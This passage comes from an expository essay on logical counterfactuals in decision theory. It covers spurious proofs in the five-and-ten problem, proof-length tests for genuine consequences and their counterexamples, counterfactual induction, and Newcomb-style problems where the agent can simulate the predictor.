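2. PA proves from the code that action 2 yields 5, so the agent's search stops at that question at the latest. To return 1, the agent must have found a proof that action 1 yields 10 or 5.
3. With the implication from line 1, PA now proves two different payoffs for action 1. So PA proves that the agent doesn't return 1.
4. In that case the world pays 0 for action 1, so the implication is true.
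5. PA can follow these lines, and by Löb's theorem it proves the implication.

If PA also proved that action 1 yields 10 or 5, it would prove that the agent doesn't take action 1 even though the agent does, which is impossible if PA is sound. For the same reason, PA can't prove that action 2 yields 10. The agent therefore goes on to check whether action 2 yields 5, then takes action 2 and gets 5.

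Fallenstein traced the error to the chicken rule, which modal UDT follows implicitly. The rule keeps "the agent returns 1" consistent with PA, but only through imagined situations in which PA proves that the agent won't take action 1 and the agent takes it because of that proof. In this world, those are exactly the situations that pay 0, so a method that evaluates action 1 by them assigns it a payoff of 0.

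We can't detect the mistake from the list of proved payoffs. Fallenstein compared this with a world that rewards action 1 if PA is consistent and action 2 if it isn't. In that world, modal UDT proves no payoff for either action and takes its default action, so we can at least see that it lacks information. By contrast, in the world above, PA proves exactly one payoff for each action and refutes neither. The agent has acted correctly by the standard of choosing whatever S proves to be best.

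The optimality result for modal UDT doesn't apply, because the payoff depends on what PA proves about the agent and not only on the agent's action. An agent that searches for proofs in PA plus "PA is consistent" does get the 10. The same failure occurs, though, if the payoff depends on what that stronger system proves about the agent.

### Does the agent control whether PA is consistent?

A reader of Eisenstat's first version suggested in the agent's defence, but mostly didn't believe, that the agent has discovered what its action controls. PA can't prove its own consistency, so an agent that reasons in PA has no grounds for treating consistency as settled. It may think that its action decides whether arithmetic is consistent, and that if it took action 1, arithmetic would turn out to be inconsistent and it would get 0.

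Eisenstat had considered a similar view, on which the consequences of an action depend on what the reasoner knows. He objected that ignorance would explain why PA couldn't settle the payoff of action 1, or why someone might give some weight to both 10 and 0. Ignorance would leave the agent's influence over arithmetic open, but PA proves that the payoff is 0, which is a definite connection that nobody built into the world.

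*A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* locates the fault in the second line of the proof, which infers from the agent's taking action 1 that its search must have succeeded. The search causes the action, so this step goes from effect back to cause. The step is logically valid, but it isn't what people mean when they ask what would happen if the agent took action 1.

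Eisenstat compared this with causal graphs, where we evaluate an action by cutting its links to its causes and following only its effects. If we cut the link between the search and the action, taking action 1 no longer implies that the search succeeded. The proof then stops at line 2, and the payoff depends on whether PA is consistent, as it should. He added that logic doesn't yet have a good equivalent of cutting these links.

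His diagnosis is convincing for this world, but a rule forbidding all such inferences would exclude too much. In Newcomb's problem with a separate predictor program, the agent gets the million only by inferring from its own action what the predictor returned, although the action doesn't cause the prediction. A usable rule would have to allow that inference but forbid inferring from the action whether the search succeeded.

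## Does a shorter proof mark a genuine consequence of an action?

An agent that could recognize spurious implications could discard them, and would need neither a guard nor an oracle. Proof length looked like a promising way to recognize them, because intended proofs are often short, while refuting an action takes a proof about as long as the agent's search limit. From 2011 on, several people tried to build a general test on this difference.

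### The test from 2011

In the discussion of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, a reader suggested calling "P implies Q" silly if the shortest way to prove it is to prove "not P" or to prove Q, meaning that one of these has a strictly shorter proof than the implication itself. Someone replied that people had already proposed this on the workshop's mailing list.

The test works in the five-and-ten world. Suppose a fixed-length agent with N = 10,000 takes the 10:

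- A()=1 ⇒ U()=5 has a proof of, say, 300 symbols. Any proof that the agent doesn't take action 1 has almost 10,000 symbols or more, and a sound S doesn't prove U()=5, which is false. So the implication is serious.
- The usual proof of A()=1 ⇒ U()=0 refutes action 1 and then adds a line. The refutation alone is shorter, so the implication is silly.

In other worlds the test rejects correct implications. If the world returns 10 whatever the agent does, the easiest way to prove A()=1 ⇒ U()=10 is to prove U()=10, so the test classifies the implication as silly. Another comment in the same discussion suggested that an unconditional proof of the outcome is harmless, which would mean dropping the half of the test that rejects such implications.

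The test can also misclassify a genuine consequence. In the padded world, where the intended proof that action 2 yields 10 takes 5,000,000 symbols, an agent with N = 10,000 takes the action that yields 5. Suppose S can prove in 1,000,000 symbols that this agent doesn't take action 2. The shortest proof of A()=2 ⇒ U()=10 then starts by refuting A()=2, so the test counts the implication as silly, although action 2 really does yield 10.

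The test also accepts at least one wrong implication. In Eisenstat's world that rewards consistency, PA has a short proof that the better action yields 0, but PA proves neither that the agent doesn't take that action nor that the payoff is 0. Slepnev's objection about padding the proof system also applies to this test, as it does to any test that compares proof lengths.

### Garrabrant's conjecture

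In May 2015, at a MIRI workshop on decision theory, Scott Garrabrant conjectured that if "P implies Q" has a much shorter proof than "P implies not Q", then Q is a genuine consequence of P. Most of the participants expected this to be false. When they looked for a counterexample and couldn't find one, they began calling it the "Trolljecture".

The condition is closer to the 2011 test than it looks. Suppose "P implies Q" has a proof of 300 symbols, the shortest refutation of P has 10,000, and joining two proofs adds 20 symbols.

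1. The refutation of P also proves "P implies not Q", so that implication needs at most 10,020 symbols.
2. Proofs of "P implies Q" and "P implies not Q" together refute P. So "P implies not Q" needs at least 10,000 − 300 − 20 = 9,680 symbols.

Comparing the proof length of an implication with that of its opposite is therefore almost the same as comparing it with the length of a refutation of its premise. Garrabrant's version requires a wide gap between the two lengths and does not depend on whether Q has a proof of its own.

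This also explains why counterexamples were hard to find. Most spurious proofs refute the action, and every payoff for that action can then be proved at almost the same length. Neither of two opposite implications then has a much shorter proof than the other, so the conjecture doesn't apply. A counterexample needs a short proof of a wrong payoff in a world where any refutation of the action is very long or doesn't exist.

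Garrabrant deliberately left "genuine consequence" undefined because he thought a definition would solve many open problems in decision theory. He gave examples instead. In Newcomb's problem, "the box is empty" is a genuine consequence of "I take both boxes", whether or not I take both. Similarly, a huge class of problems reduces to 3SAT, a problem about logical formulas, so a fast method for all of them is a genuine consequence of a fast method for 3SAT, even if no such method exists.

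He could have made "much shorter" precise by requiring that one length exceed some computable function of the other. But then no single pair of statements could refute the conjecture, because its defender could always choose a faster-growing function. He suggested reading it as "half as long" until someone found a counterexample.

He also didn't say which proof system to use for measuring the lengths. He wanted to rule out an easy kind of counterexample, in which "P implies not Q" has no proof in PA but a very short one in a stronger system, and that short proof is our only reason for thinking Q isn't a consequence of P.

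One commenter objected that a false equation such as 5263 = 3126 doesn't seem to bring about every statement that it doesn't quickly contradict. It is hard to believe that some map would need five colours if the equation were true, and it seems much more likely that some similar false equation would also be true. PA refutes 5263 = 3126 in a few steps, so it can derive from the equation both that such a map exists and that none does, in proofs of similar length. The example is therefore not a counterexample to Garrabrant's conjecture, which says only that a much shorter proof is sufficient for a genuine consequence. The objection applies to the converse, and it shows that the conjecture can't serve as a definition. Subtracting 100 from each side gives another false equation that looks like a genuine consequence of the first, but PA refutes that one just as quickly, so the condition doesn't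 pick it out.

Eisenstat's world then refuted the conjecture itself. In the version with a length limit in *A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals*, PA itself proves both implications, the right one at far greater length. This answers the objection that the world is the kind of case Garrabrant wanted to rule out because PA plus "PA is consistent" has a short proof that the better action yields 10. Using that stronger system doesn't help the original conjecture much. The system has short proofs of both payoffs, so the conjecture gives no answer instead of the wrong one.

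### A value between 0 and 1

*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tries to get an answer out of that stronger system. The idea came from a conversation with Jonathan Lee and Holger Dell at a later MIRI workshop. We add "the agent takes action 1" to the axioms even though they refute it, which makes them inconsistent. An inconsistent system proves everything, but it proves some statements much sooner than others. Let d(Y) be the length of the shortest proof of a statement Y from these axioms. Then:

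value of Y = d(not Y) / (d(not Y) + d(Y))

If the axioms are consistent and prove Y, then "not Y" has no proof, so d(not Y) is infinite and the value is 1. If the axioms are inconsistent, they prove both Y and "not Y", so both lengths are finite, and the value is close to 1 when Y has a much shorter proof than "not Y".

In Eisenstat's world, the axioms are PA, "PA is consistent" and A()=1. U()=10 then follows almost at once from the world's code, since the agent takes action 1 and PA is consistent. To prove U()=0, we first have to use Gödel's second theorem to show that if PA is consistent, the agent takes action 2. That contradicts A()=1, so anything follows, including U()=0. With invented proof lengths of 400 symbols for U()=10 and 19,600 for its negation, the value of U()=10 is 19,600/20,000 = 0.98 and the value of U()=0 is about 0.02. This is the answer we want, although according to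 the post there might be a much shorter proof of U()=0.

The revived conjecture is that the genuine consequences of an action are the outcomes with high values, if the axioms include a strong enough consistency statement. It covers only agents and worlds that provability logic can describe, because such a statement settles what they do.

A commenter proved that two different payoffs can't both have very high values. Suppose the shortest contradiction from the axioms has 6,000 symbols. Proofs of U()=10 and U()=0 together give a contradiction, so at least one of them has 3,000 symbols or more, ignoring the few symbols needed to join them. The negation of that payoff follows from the contradiction in about 6,000 symbols, so that payoff's value is at most about 6,000/9,000, or two thirds.

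The values don't add up like probabilities, though. The post gives an example with two statements, Y and Z, whose proofs have nothing to do with each other or with the contradiction. Let the shortest contradiction again have 6,000 symbols, and let Y have a proof of 3,000 and Z one of 2,000:

- Y has the value 6,000/(6,000 + 3,000), about 0.67.
- "Y and Z" has a proof of about 5,000 symbols, so its value is 6,000/11,000, about 0.55.
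- "Y and not Z" has no proof much shorter than the contradiction, and its negation needs at least 2,000 symbols. So its value is at least 2,000/8,000, or 0.25.

Since Z is either true or false, the last two values should add up to 0.67, but they add up to at least 0.80. The discrepancy is small if Y, Z or one of their negations has a much shorter proof than the contradiction does.

The values also depend on how quickly the axioms lead to a contradiction. The post considers this partly an advantage. A mathematician can reason quite well about what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, because the theorem's proof is so long, but can say very little about a world in which 1 + 1 = 3. However, mathematicians also reasoned sensibly in naive set theory before Russell found the short contradiction in it, and the values don't reflect that. A commenter suggested measuring how long a particular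 reasoner takes to find a proof. That fits the history better, but it makes what would have happened depend on the reasoner.

Another comment pointed out that adding known theorems to the axioms changes the values. If the axioms in Eisenstat's world include Gödel's second theorem, the contradiction comes much sooner. Suppose the proof that U() isn't 10 shrinks from 19,600 symbols to 1,600. The value of U()=10 then drops from 0.98 to 0.80, even though PA could already prove everything we added.

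### A world with a hard question in it

Eisenstat found a counterexample to this version too. Let X be a statement about the result of some enormous, irregular computation, and suppose that neither X nor its negation has a proof unless it is far longer than n symbols:

```
def U():
    if A() == 1:
        return 10 if X else 0
    return 5

def A():
    if PA has a proof of "A()=1 implies U()=10" with fewer than n symbols:
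        return 1
    return 2
```

The agent returns 2 and gets 5. If its search had succeeded, PA could verify the proof it found, prove that the agent returns 1 and gets 10, and so prove X too quickly. The payoff for action 1 depends only on X. If X is false, a program that always returns 1 gets 0.

Now add two axioms to PA: that everything PA proves is true, and that A()=1.

1. The agent returns 1, so by its code PA has a proof of A()=1 ⇒ U()=10.
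2. Everything PA proves is true, so this implication is true.
3. Therefore U()=10.

This proof is very short and works whether X is true or false. A proof of U()=0 would have to establish "not X" or find a contradiction in the axioms. Eisenstat argued that such a proof should need at least about n symbols because X has nothing to do with the decision, but didn't prove that both routes are long. The value of U()=10 is then close to 1 even when action 1 would really have yielded 0.

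This argument uses the axiom that PA is sound, but it still works against the revived conjecture, which adds only the weaker consistency statements. The computation behind X finishes, so a consistent PA can't prove anything false about its result, and line 2 follows from consistency alone. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* acknowledges in a note that its version of the conjecture fails, although one could object that the conjecture covers only agents that provability logic can describe, and provability logic can't express a length limit. Eisenstat later remarked that the example wasn't deep, since statements that are hard to evaluate are easy to produce.

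One commenter at first defended the result. If the agent takes action 1, its search must have succeeded and X must be true, so U()=10 looked like a clear consequence. The commenter then noticed that this argument reasoned backwards from the action to the mathematics behind it, the same step that had broken the original conjecture. Replacing every copy of the agent's code with the action would avoid that step, but it would miss other algorithms that depend on the same mathematical facts. The commenter still considered proof length the best candidate for an objective account, arguing that an agent has to reason backwards a short way to recognize algorithms related to its own.

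That is a reasonable defence of some backward reasoning, but the length test still fails. The inferences from the action to a matching predictor and from the action to X can both be short, so length doesn't distinguish them.

Others hoped to block backward steps by treating proof length as time. A statement whose shortest proof has k symbols would become known at time k, and influence would run only from earlier statements to later ones. Eisenstat found it absurd that there should be a fact about whether 417 × 596 = 248,532 comes before or after 251 × 622 = 156,122. Another participant noted that delaying all simple additions by one step would probably work just as well.

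### Counterfactual induction

Logical induction assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It treats the probabilities as market prices and sets them so that no trader with limited computing power can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Counterfactual Induction, a series of posts that includes *Counterfactual Induction Algorithm Sketch Fixpoint Proof*, changes this method so that the prices describe what would follow from an impossible supposition.

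One could instead calculate conditional probabilities from the ordinary prices. But a logical inductor may learn that a supposition is false, and give it a tiny probability, long before it can find the disproof. The conditional probability is then one tiny number divided by another, which traders can distort very cheaply.

Let H be a finite set of statements that we suppose to be true. The first attempt at a value for Y was:

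(length of the shortest contradiction from H and Y) / (length of the shortest contradiction from H)

If H leads to a contradiction in 10,000 symbols, and adding Y shortens this to 500, Y has the value 0.05. If H is consistent but refutes Y, the value is 0, as it should be. But if Y has nothing to do with the contradiction in H, adding Y doesn't shorten the proof, and neither does adding "not Y", so both get the value 1.

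The construction therefore uses this ratio, with a small change to its denominator, only as an upper limit. Within these limits, it allows any assignment of values with the following properties:

- H itself has the value 1.
- The values of Y and "not Y" add up to 1.
- The value of "Y or Z" is at most the sum of the values of Y and Z.
- If H makes two statements equivalent by propositional logic alone, they have the same value.

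The market's prices also have these four properties, and if Z follows from H and Y by propositional logic, the price of Z is at least the price of Y. The main theorem is that for any combined betting strategy of the traders, there are prices at which the strategy can't gain, whichever allowed assignment is the real one. The proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a standard tool for showing that a market has an equilibrium. A program can approximate such prices by searching for them.

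The theorem assumes that an allowed assignment always exists. The series reports a way to satisfy the other requirements but does not prove that the rule for "Y or Z" is compatible with them. It also leaves one lemma, and the question of what else the prices can come to reflect, to later posts.

The construction gives up the rule that the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes add up. Suppose exactly one of four events happens, and every group of one, two or three events has the value 0.5. This satisfies the four properties listed above. Suppose a trader uses these values as prices and bets on each of the four statements that leave out one event, such as "the first, second or third event happens". Each bet pays 1 if its statement is true. Exactly three of the statements will be true, so the bets pay 3 in total but cost only 2, and the trader makes a certain profit of 1. To prevent this,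 the market has to set prices that are ordinary probabilities.

This is therefore a problem for an agent that compares actions by expected payoff. Suppose the four events are payoffs of 0, 5, 10 and 15, each with the value 0.5. Multiplying each payoff by its value and adding the results gives 15, as if the best payoff were certain. Dividing by the total value of 2 gives 7.5. The posts don't specify which number an agent should use, or whether either would lead it to choose well.

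The construction also fails to avoid Eisenstat's second counterexample. Let H contain A()=1 and the few axioms needed for the three-line proof of U()=10. Adding U()=0 to H gives a contradiction almost at once. If H alone needs about n symbols to reach a contradiction, the upper limit on the value of U()=0 is close to 0. This again nearly excludes the payoff of 0, even if X is false and 0 is the right answer. The theorem protects the market from traders who know more about proof lengths than its prices reflect, but it doesn't help if proof lengths are the wrong thing to predict.

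### Proofs as paths through a graph

In 2019, Donald Hobson tried to make such tests depend less on the choice of formal system. His three-part series, *Logical Counterfactuals and Proposition graphs*, describes logic in terms of which statements are equivalent and treats a proof as a path through an infinite maze.

In Hobson's graph, every expression is a point. Ten rules connect points that differ by one simple change, such as removing a double negation or swapping the two sides of an "and". For example, one swap leads from "(p or q) and not q" to "not q and (p or q)". A statement of propositional logic is a theorem if a path connects it to "true", and a contradiction if a path connects it to "false". Hobson then sketched how to extend the graph to numbers and quantifiers, and outlined a proof that any formal system whose proofs a program can check has a graph of this kind. He said these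 proofs weren't fully formal.

The third part defines when two theories are the same apart from notation. Hobson's example starts with a small theory of the whole numbers that has two operations. The operation a adds 1, b subtracts 1, and the rules are that a and b cancel in either order. Another theory has the operations f, g and h, and its rules look different. One rule lets us remove three f's followed by two g's, and another lets us replace an f with an h and a g. But if f adds 2, g subtracts 3 and h adds 5, all the second theory's rules are correct statements about whole numbers.

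To translate the first theory into the second, we replace each a with two f's and a g, since 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, and each b with an f and a g, since 2 − 3 = −1. A similar translation goes the other way. Two expressions are connected in one theory exactly when their translations are connected in the other, and translating an expression into the other theory and back gives an expression connected to the original. The theories are therefore equivalent by Hobson's definition, although a path between two expressions may have a different length in each.

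Hobson hoped to average over all equivalent theories, giving simpler ones more weight. This would answer Slepnev's complaint about tampering, because a system padded with pointless lines would be only one of many versions and would get little weight because of its added complexity. The resulting measure would resemble proof length but vary more gradually between statements. The series ends without defining this average, so it assigns no value to any counterfactual, and an agent could not use it to choose an action.

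Even a finished version would have trouble with Eisenstat's first counterexample. With an unlimited search, PA proves that the better action yields 0 and has no proof that it yields 10. Hobson's translations preserve which expressions are connected, so every theory equivalent to PA has a path to the wrong implication and none to the right one. Weighting those theories differently cannot fix this.

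## Can a longer search make the agent do worse?

So far, a longer search has only taken the agent more time. It can also make the agent do worse if the world contains a predictor that can follow a short search but not a long one. The payoffs then depend on N, and the fixed-length agent's guarantee assumes that they don't.

### A predictor that the agent can simulate

The standard example is called "agent simulates predictor". Slepnev posted it in May 2011 under the title *Example decision theory problem*, and the informal argument comes from Gary Drescher, another participant in these discussions. It is Newcomb's problem with a predictor that has far less computing power than the agent. In a simple version, the predictor searches for a proof of at most B symbols that the agent takes only the second box:

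```
def P():
    if T has a proof of "A()=1" with at most B symbols:
        return 1
    return 2

def U():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 1000000 if P() == 1 else 0
    return box2 + (box1 if A() == 2 else 0)
```

Let T be the predictor's proof system, which may be S or a stronger one, and assume that S and T are both sound. Let A() be the fixed-length agent, with N large enough that a proof can include every step of P()'s run. N must be extremely large, since P() checks about 2^B texts.

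1. S proves what P() returns by going through its run. Let x be the resulting amount in the second box, either 0 or 1,000,000.
2. The agent therefore finds A()=1 ⇒ U()=x and A()=2 ⇒ U()=x + 1,000.
3. To return 1, it would also need a proof that action 1 yields at least x + 1,000. It would then take action 1 and get only x, so S would have proved something false. The agent returns 2.
4. T is sound, so it doesn't prove A()=1. The predictor finds no proof, the second box is empty, and the agent gets 1,000.

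The agent would take both boxes even if it found the second box full, so a predictor that makes no mistakes can't fill it. A one-line program that always returns 1 gets 1,000,000, because T has a very short proof of what that program does.

The proof that action 1 pays 0 is an intended proof, though one reader called that payoff spurious, because it follows the world's code and doesn't rely on the agent refusing action 1. N covers the intended proofs for both actions, and the agent takes the better of the two, given what the predictor has done. The guarantee doesn't cover how the predictor would have treated an agent with different code.

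In Slepnev's formal model, the predictor proves that the agent takes both boxes. The predictor has less computing power than the agent but stronger axioms, so it can use the consistency of S, which line 3 requires and S can't prove.

### A shorter search in the same world

A fixed-length agent with a much smaller N can get the million from this predictor. Let B be 10^1,000 and N be 400, with an alphabet of two symbols:

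1. S can prove that A() checks fewer than 2^401 texts, or about 5 × 10^120.
2. T can prove the result of such a run by writing it out. The proof is at most polynomial in the length of the run. Even the fifth power of 5 × 10^120 is far below 10^1,000.
3. So if the agent returns 1, T has a proof of this within B symbols, and the second box is full. S can prove this general fact without writing out the run, which gives it a short proof of A()=1 ⇒ U()=1,000,000.
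4. If that proof fits into 400 symbols, the agent finds it. It always gets the highest payoff it has proved, so it gets at least 1,000,000.
5. It can't get 1,001,000, because the second box would then be full although the agent takes both, and T would have proved something false. So the agent returns 1.

A proof that quotes both programs would actually need more than 400 symbols, but a larger N only requires a larger B. With N = 400 the agent gets 1,000,000, and with N large enough for a proof that writes out the run of P(), it gets 1,000. For values in between, neither argument shows what the agent does.

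### Which side has the stronger axioms

Orthonormal's *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* (2015) compares two games between a predictor and an agent that looks for the highest payoff first. In the game that goes well, the predictor searches all proofs in PA, and the agent searches proofs in the usual set theory up to a length limit:

1. Set theory proves that PA is sound. So if PA proves that the agent takes one box, it does.
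2. The agent always finishes, so if it takes one box, PA can prove this by writing out the run.
3. Set theory therefore has a short proof that the second box is full exactly when the agent takes only that box.
4. The agent asks first about 1,001,000 and finds no proof. It then asks about 1,000,000, finds a proof for action 1, and takes one box. The predictor proves this and fills the box.

In the other game the two sides swap methods. The agent searches all of PA, and the predictor searches set theory up to the limit. If the second box is full, PA proves this from the predictor's run, so on its first question the agent finds a proof that taking both boxes yields 1,001,000. If the second box is empty, PA proves that taking both yields 1,000 and doesn't prove a higher payoff. The agent takes both boxes in either case. Set theory proves this quickly, so the predictor leaves the second box empty.

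The follow-up, *Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles*, uses an idea of Jessica Taylor's to remove the length limits. One side uses a halting oracle to search for proofs in set theory. The other has a more powerful oracle but weaker axioms, namely PA plus every true statement that all numbers have some mechanically checkable property. The agent again wins if it has the stronger axioms and loses if it has the more powerful oracle, so the failure doesn't require either search to be finite.

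An agent with stronger axioms can trust the predictor without simulating it. But in both pairs of games, the agent that trusts the predictor also can't simulate it, so the comparison doesn't show whether the trust or the inability to simulate saves the agent.

### A predictor with a time limit

In Slepnev's limited predictor problem of March 2012, for which he gave Wei Dai much of the credit, the predictor simulates the agent for t steps instead of using proofs. If the agent hasn't finished by then, the predictor assumes that the agent will take both boxes, so it leaves the second box empty.

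The agent from *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* solves this problem if t is high enough. The predictor can run the agent's code, including its oracle calls, and each call returns at once, so the agent's running time is short and S can prove an upper bound on it. If that bound is below t, S proves that the prediction always matches the action, and the agent takes one box, as in the ordinary Newcomb's problem.

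An agent without an oracle has to search for the same proof before time runs out. The fixed-length agent checks about 2^N texts, so N must be at least L and 2^N must be well below t. Suppose t is 10^100 and L is 250. With N = 250, the agent checks about 4 × 10^75 texts, and the predictor has more than 10^24 steps for each. S can prove that the agent finishes in time, so the agent finds both intended proofs and gets 1,000,000. With N = 400, the agent checks more than 10^120 texts. The predictor stops long before the agent does, so the agent can get at most 1,000.

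For most values of t, no such N exists. A number is algorithmically random if no program that prints it is much shorter than the number in binary. The number 10^100 has 333 binary digits but isn't random, because "10**100" describes it in a few symbols. Most numbers of that size have no such description, because there are too few short programs. Fewer than one in 250,000 of the numbers with 333 binary digits has a program at least 20 bits shorter than itself.

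Suppose that t is large and random:

1. The predictor's code contains t, so the code has about log2 t bits or more.
2. Any proof about the world has to quote this code, so it is longer than log2 t.
3. A search through all texts of that length takes more than t steps.
4. So the predictor gives up before the agent finds any proof, and the second box is empty.

Giving the predictor more time doesn't help the agent. Doubling t adds one binary digit to the world's code, and one more digit in the proof doubles the length of the agent's search, so the search grows along with t. A program that returns 1 without reading the world's code gets the million for any t larger than the few steps it takes to run.

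Slepnev told a reader that he had expected to write a program that works for every t above some minimum, until he found this obstacle. He instead obtained an agent that works for values of t that are large but have a short definition. It resembles his guarded agent, whose guard has the length f(K), but it also takes its own running time into account. It looks for statements of the form "if A() returns a within a certain time, then U() returns u", where a function g gives the time allowed for a proof of a given length.

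This agent succeeds whenever t is greater than g(L). With f(K) = 10^K, g grows as a double exponential, so Slepnev's result covers worlds that define t with triple exponentials or a more compact notation. If L is 200, the guard alone must check about 2^(10^200) texts. A limit of 10^(10^(10^10)) steps is enough for that, but 10^100 is not, even though its definition is just as short. A guard of K + 1 might finish within 10^100 steps, but it excludes fewer spurious proofs. So a longer guard, which earlier only added running time, can now make the agent lose the million.

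A reader asked whether the statements had to mention the running time, since the same limit would be implicit in any proof about the action. Slepnev answered that mentioning it makes the intended statement easier to prove, because the proof can assume that the agent finishes in time instead of proving it. He conceded that an agent without this clause might also find a proof, and they didn't settle the question.

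### A guard against predicting the predictor

In March 2012 Nesov proposed adapting his finite guard to the case where the agent can simulate the predictor. The adapted guard protects the predictor's choice, instead of the agent's own action, from the agent's search.

Nesov assumed a predictor like P() above, which tries to prove that the agent takes one box and otherwise predicts two. The agent first searches for proofs for M steps, and takes both boxes if it proves in that time that the predictor will predict one box. But the predictor predicts one box only if it has a proof that the agent takes one box. So if both proof systems are sound, the agent can't prove within M steps that the predictor will predict one box. He hoped that this would make the agent simple enough for the predictor to follow, while leaving the agent a short proof of "if I take one box, the predictor predicts one box".

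Slepnev asked whether the predictor would then predict two boxes, since the agent takes two as soon as it foresees a favourable prediction. Nesov replied that the guard prevents the agent from foreseeing a favourable prediction within M steps, but the predictor can still make one.

Wei Dai wrote that neither he nor Slepnev understood this answer. If the predictor predicts one box, this can be proved by writing out the predictor's run, and the length of that proof is proportional to the predictor's running time. An agent that checks all proofs up to a large enough length must find it. Wei Dai didn't see how the guard could prevent that, except by making the predictor predict two boxes.

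Nesov answered that the agent never searches that far. It finds the conditional statement early and acts on it, and M is "a very small number here, compared to agent's potential capability". This removes the contradiction, but the agent now needs to stop early as well as use the guard. The fixed-length agent with N = 400 also stops early, and it gets the million without a guard.

Wei Dai also asked how the agent would know which parts of the world are opponents whose choices it should keep unpredictable. He called this "a potentially show-stopping problem". Nesov said that he was collecting uses of one trick, not proposing a complete decision algorithm. He suggested that an agent should perhaps make all sorts of events unpredictable in this sense, as long as they stay predictable on the assumption that it takes a particular action. He thought this combination might be what it means to control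 an event.

Slepnev listed a formal proof that the agent takes one box, and that the predictor predicts this, among the open problems. Nobody seems to have supplied one. Orthonormal's successful game works without the guard and gives the agent the stronger axioms. A contributor who reviewed Slepnev's list of open problems thirteen years after he wrote it still included "agent simulates predictor".

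A later participant doubted that the proof exists. To stop early for a good reason, the agent must reach a point in its search where it can still prove that the predictor could follow it if it acted now, and can already prove that the predictor makes no mistakes, so that taking both boxes can't yield 1,001,000. The participant thought it very unlikely that any proof length meets both conditions, because of the bounded version of Löb's theorem.

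The lower bound of Friedman and Pudlak explains why. If T had a proof of a contradiction slightly shorter than B symbols, it would prove A()=1 within the limit, and the second box would be full whatever the agent did. So to prove that taking both boxes yields only 1,000, S must rule out such contradictions, unless it refutes action 2 instead. If T is at least as strong as S, ruling them out takes at least B^ε symbols for some fixed ε > 0. Searching all texts of that length takes far more than B steps when B is large, so the predictor can no longer predict the agent's action by writing out its run.

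The agent with N = 400 avoids this problem because it doesn't need a payoff for action 2. It stops at a limit that someone else chose and takes the best payoff it has found. Agents that wait for a proved payoff for every action, such as the first-proof agent and Slepnev's guarded agent, can't avoid the problem this way. In orthonormal's successful game, the problem doesn't arise because a single proof in set theory shows that PA is sound.

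### Is the search too long, or is the agent unable to stop?

The search length can explain the agent's failure in each of these worlds. An agent with N = 400 gets the million from the predictor that searches for proofs, and one with N = 250 gets it from the predictor with a limit of 10^100 steps. These agents differ from the ones that fail only in N. A designer who knew the predictor could choose an N that gets the million.

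Slepnev blamed the decision theory instead. He said that its formal versions "have no concept of 'stop thinking'", because they choose an action but treat the time spent choosing it as given. His agent for the limited predictor problem chooses both the action and the running time. It works out how the payoff depends on them, then returns the chosen action within the chosen time. He thought this approach could extend to memory use, or to a program that sometimes decides to waste time. The limited predictor problem doesn't require wasting time, because returning the same action earlier never lowers the payoff.

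Another contributor thought that the harm comes from acting on the long proof, not from generating it. An agent could simulate the predictor and then ignore the result, if its rules allowed that. Some variants of the problem require something similar. In one, the agent gets nothing unless its output includes a correct simulation of the predictor, so it can't stop early. It would have to decide to take one box before finishing the simulation. A defender of one proposed algorithm suggested splitting the output into parts and deciding about each separately, then conceded that this might be harder than it first looked.

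Others denied that the agent makes a mistake. One contributor argued that the predictor might as well be a rock with "two boxes" written on it, because the problem statement fixes its answer whatever the agent chooses. Someone replied that the predictor reaches its answer by reasoning about the agent, and predicts two boxes because it knows the agent will simulate it and exploit whatever it finds. In the discussion of *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, a commenter granted that taking both boxes may be right for an agent that doesn't know whether the predictor's axioms are consistent, but still found it worrying that PA proves a payoff of 0 for taking one box and doesn't prove 1,000,000, when it might have proved both or neither.

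Slepnev's diagnosis is the better one because no single N suits every world, though the search length does explain each individual failure. In the padded version of the five-and-ten world, the agent needs an N of at least 5,000,000 to find the 10. With a predictor that stops after 10^100 steps, any N above about 330 costs the agent the million. To do well in both, an agent has to work out from the world's code how long to search. Even that isn't enough when t is random, because an agent that searches through all texts in order runs out of time before it reaches its first proof about the world.
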